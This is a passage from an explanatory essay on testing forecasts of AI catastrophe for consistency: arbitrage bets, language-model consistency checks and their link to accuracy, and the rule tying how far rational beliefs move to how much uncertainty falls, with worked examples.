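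If the forecaster says 3% for a catastrophe by 2030 and 2% for one by 2050, the bettor sells the first contract for 3 cents and buys the second for 2. If the catastrophe comes by 2030, both contracts pay and the payouts cancel out. If it comes after 2030 but by 2050, only the second contract pays, and the bettor holds it. The bettor makes at least a cent in every case.

Conditional forecasts take a few more steps. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to some warning event, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. These figures imply an overall risk of 4%, but the forecaster says 6%. A bettor can then do the following:

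1. Sell a contract on the catastrophe for 6 cents.
2. Buy a contract on the catastrophe given the warning for 10 cents, with a refund if there is no warning.
3. Buy a contract on the catastrophe given no warning for 2.5 cents, with a refund if there is a warning.
4. Bet 1.5 cents on the warning at the forecaster's 20%, which returns 7.5 cents if it happens.

If the catastrophe happens, the bettor owes a dollar on the first contract and collects a dollar on whichever conditional contract is still valid. These payments cancel, so the profit depends only on the contract prices and the small bet. It is 6 − 10 − 1.5 + 7.5 = 2 cents with a warning and 6 − 2.5 − 1.5 = 2 cents without one. This sure profit equals the gap between the 6% forecast and the 4% it should have been.

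Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a refined version in which the price changes as the bettor trades. Moving the probability of an outcome from a to b earns log(b/a) dollars if that outcome occurs. In the first example the best plan is to move the event from 50% to about 45% and its opposite from 60% to about 55%, which earns about a cent either way. If p and q are the forecasts for an event and its opposite, the sure profit is

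Profit = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

A ten-point error counts for more under this measure when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite add up to 110%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so both pairs are off by ten points. But the second pair gives a sure profit of 0.057, over five times as much as the first.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit reaches 0.01, roughly the level in the 50% and 60% example. That threshold is sensible for elections but far too lenient for catastrophes. A forecaster who said 0.5% by 2030 and 0.05% by 2050 would be contradicting themselves by a factor of ten, but they would pass the check because the sure profit is only 0.0023. A dashboard of small probabilities should also check ratios.

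### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested two OpenAI models on 380 questions about events and quantities in later years. The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, this means the probabilities of an event and of its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

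| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sporting records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model was much more consistent on the three simple checks but only slightly more consistent on the last. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate fell to 2.9% on negation but rose to 17.3% on rewording. A model can apparently improve on one check without its forecasts becoming more coherent overall.

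Skill doesn't guarantee consistency either. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human. When there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning, but in one case it changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy by comparing eight language models, most of them in more than one version, on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's sure-profit score and its Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

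| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| One event implies another (as with dates) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional sum | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The three checks that suit a risk dashboard best are among the less reliable guides to accuracy. The check that multiplies conditional probabilities was much more reliable, perhaps because it is harder to pass by habit. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and conditional-sum checks but fails this one, because 50% times 50% is 25%.

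Some of the correlation arises because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions, not far below the combined consistency figures. Consistency was therefore only a slightly better guide to forecasting skill than an exam. Paleka and colleagues suggest that the link between consistency and accuracy may also hold over longer periods, and they have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone who records forecasts on these now will be able to test this in two years.

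The link between consistency and accuracy also weakens when someone tries to exploit it. Paleka and colleagues treated a model's answers to related questions as prices, bet them against one another, and used the resulting prices as corrected forecasts. This made the model more consistent on the checks they used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

If a model gives an event 10% and its opposite 60%, the two forecasts fall 30 points short of 100%, and adding half the shortfall to each produces 25% and 75%. Raising the event's forecast from 10% to 25% improves it if the 60% was sound, but makes it worse if the 10% was. Someone therefore has to find out which forecast had the better reasons behind it.

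Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to do exactly this. They gave forecasts by GPT-5.1 on groups of related questions, together with its written reasoning, to a smaller model that they had trained to reconcile them. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, these were the changes from the original forecasts:

| Method | Brier score | Violations of the date rule and similar rules |
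|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did the least for accuracy, and one reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues hid the written reasoning from the trained model, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Consistency checks therefore seem most useful for finding forecasts to reconsider. Used as a score, they reward a forecaster for making the numbers agree with each other. Much of the best method's gain may also come from combining several forecasts, since a plain average of ten runs achieved about two-thirds of it.

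### Do forecasts change as they should?

Forecasters should also be consistent over time. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% today but expects to put it at 15% next year, they already expect to see evidence that justifies a higher figure, so they should raise the forecast now. A rational forecast can rise or fall, but the average of its possible future values must equal its present value.

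A second rule concerns how much forecasts move. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that people who learn from evidence should become more certain, on average, to the same degree that they change their minds. They measure movement by the squared change in the probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster,

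Expected squared movement = expected fall in uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10% and is waiting for a test result. The result has a 20% chance of raising the forecast to 40% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 2.5%.

1. The average of the possible new forecasts is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, so there is no drift.
2. The expected squared movement is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.018 + 0.0045 = 0.0225.
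3. Uncertainty is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Afterwards it will be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 or 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0244, and the weighted average of these is 0.0675.
4. The expected fall in uncertainty is 0.09 − 0.0675 = 0.0225, the same as the expected movement.

(The two sides always match if there is no drift, because both then equal the average of the squared new forecasts minus the square of the old one.)

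The rule also applies to a series of revisions, with the squared movements added up. Someone who goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10% has a total movement of 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 but is as uncertain as at the start. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% should average a total of only 0.09 by the time the question resolves, so this person is probably overreacting to news. Too little movement for the certainty gained suggests that a forecaster is underreacting.

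But the rule holds only on average. In the example above, an alarming test result leaves the forecaster more uncertain than before, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A fair test therefore needs many separate series of forecasts.

A weekly dashboard will quickly produce long series, but random noise in the models' answers would look like overreaction. Kauk found that only 54% of the variation among single answers reflected real differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs. Suppose a forecast of 6% for 2050 has a random error of about one percentage point each week. The noise alone would add 0.0104 of squared movement a year. A rational forecaster's squared movement between now and 2050 should average 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and the noise would add that much in about five and a half years. Averaging several runs each week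 would reduce this noise.

FRI's choice of models could have a larger effect. If it always uses the four highest-scoring models, it will have to replace them as better ones appear. Replacing a model that estimates 1.5% with one that estimates 7.5% would change the median even if nothing had happened in the world. Kauk also found that more expensive models tend to give higher risk estimates, so upgrades could push the series upwards for years. To separate the effect of new models from the effect of real events, FRI would need to keep running the old models for a while after each change.

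Some downward drift, by contrast, is rational. Someone who accepts AIRO's figures of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050 should expect to put the 2050 risk at about 5.6% at the end of 2030 if no catastrophe has come and they have learned nothing else. The small chance that the forecast jumps to 100% balances the likely fall. But people can examine the record only if they survive, so even a rational series of forecasts would seem to drift downwards.

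Research on people suggests which errors to look for, though language models may make different ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Weekly AI news is mostly weak evidence, so human forecasters who followed it closely would probably revise their forecasts too much. After a real breakthrough they would probably revise too little, and their forecasts would then drift in the same direction for months as they caught up.

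### Predictable changes of mind about AI

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) argues that many people who think about AI make the error of expecting to change their minds. They think very capable AI will probably arrive and would frighten them when it did, but they are less worried now than those beliefs imply because the danger still seems abstract. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI agents will arrive within ten years, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if they arrived. Their estimate of the risk today must then be at least 10%. If it is 2%, they have to change one of the three numbers. Carlsmith's own estimate rose from about 5% in 2021 to over 10% a year later.

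The argument is arithmetically sound but easy to misuse. People who imagine future AI tend to picture the alarming possibilities and forget that the average should include reassuring ones, such as ten years in which capable AI causes no serious trouble. The future reaction must also be a reasonable response to evidence, so someone who expects to panic after watching a frightening film has no reason to panic in advance.

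LEAP's panelists have revised some of their forecasts. Over nine months, the experts' average rating of AI's future impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved in the direction one would expect from Carlsmith's argument, and the superforecasters, who started lower, moved almost twice as far.

A single rise doesn't show that either group was irrational, because even a forecast with no predictable drift will rise after some news and fall after other news. Having many panelists adds little evidence, because they were all watching the same events. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, and one shared surprise could have moved the whole panel. If 300 panelists' revisions have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, they provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent people. Six rises in a row, each in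 response to different news, would be much more suspicious, since the chance of that is about 1 in 64 if rises and falls are equally likely.

The ratings are also averages, which can hide most of the movement. An average rises by 0.2 if everyone moves up by 0.2, but also if half the panel moves up by 2 points and the other half moves down by 1.6. The test of movement needs a series of forecasts from each person, and these must be probabilities of definite events rather than ratings of impact. FRI's quarterly or yearly forecasts of specific outcomes would suit the test better.

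After publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, members of the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates for advanced AI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) now includes a note explaining that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, while their medians were somewhat later. Comparing 2027 with a median they gave afterwards therefore exaggerates the first revision.

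A move in each direction shows no sign of drift, but the group may have moved too much. Suppose, for illustration, that its probability of some milestone by the end of 2028 went from 40% to 25% and then to 60%. The squared movements add up to 0.0225 + 0.1225 = 0.145, while uncertainty is 0.24 both before and after. Starting from 40%, a rational forecaster should average a total movement of 0.24 by the time the question resolves. The group would have made 60% of that movement without becoming more certain. This could be overreaction, first to a disappointing year and then to an exciting one. It could also be a correct response to two conflicting pieces of news, and one series isn't enough to tell which.

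Researchers running the test on such forecasters should ask for the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, because median dates can drift even when the forecaster makes no error. If a milestone fails to arrive one year, a rational forecaster's median will usually move later, just as someone waiting for a late bus keeps pushing back their estimate of when it will come.

### Consistent, steady and wrong

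Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1% and the chance of no catastrophe at 99.9%, and repeats both numbers every week for ten years. The two numbers are consistent, and the forecast doesn't drift. Because the forecast never moves and its uncertainty never falls, both sides of Augenblick and Rabin's equation are zero. If the true chance is 20%, no test in this section will reveal the error. A second forecaster who repeats 20% every week also passes. The tests would be more likely to flag someone who studied the evidence closely and revised their forecast a little too often.

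The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld reached a more general version of this conclusion in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Seidenfeld argued that coherent forecasters who see the outcomes as they go along must be almost certain, in advance, that they will be well calibrated in the long run. The person who says 0.1% and the person who says 20% both expect this, so their confidence in their own calibration is no reason to prefer either of them.

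Seidenfeld also warned against judging forecasters by their calibration over a short period. A forecaster judged this way may do better to ignore special knowledge about a particular case and quote the frequency for a larger, more predictable class of cases.
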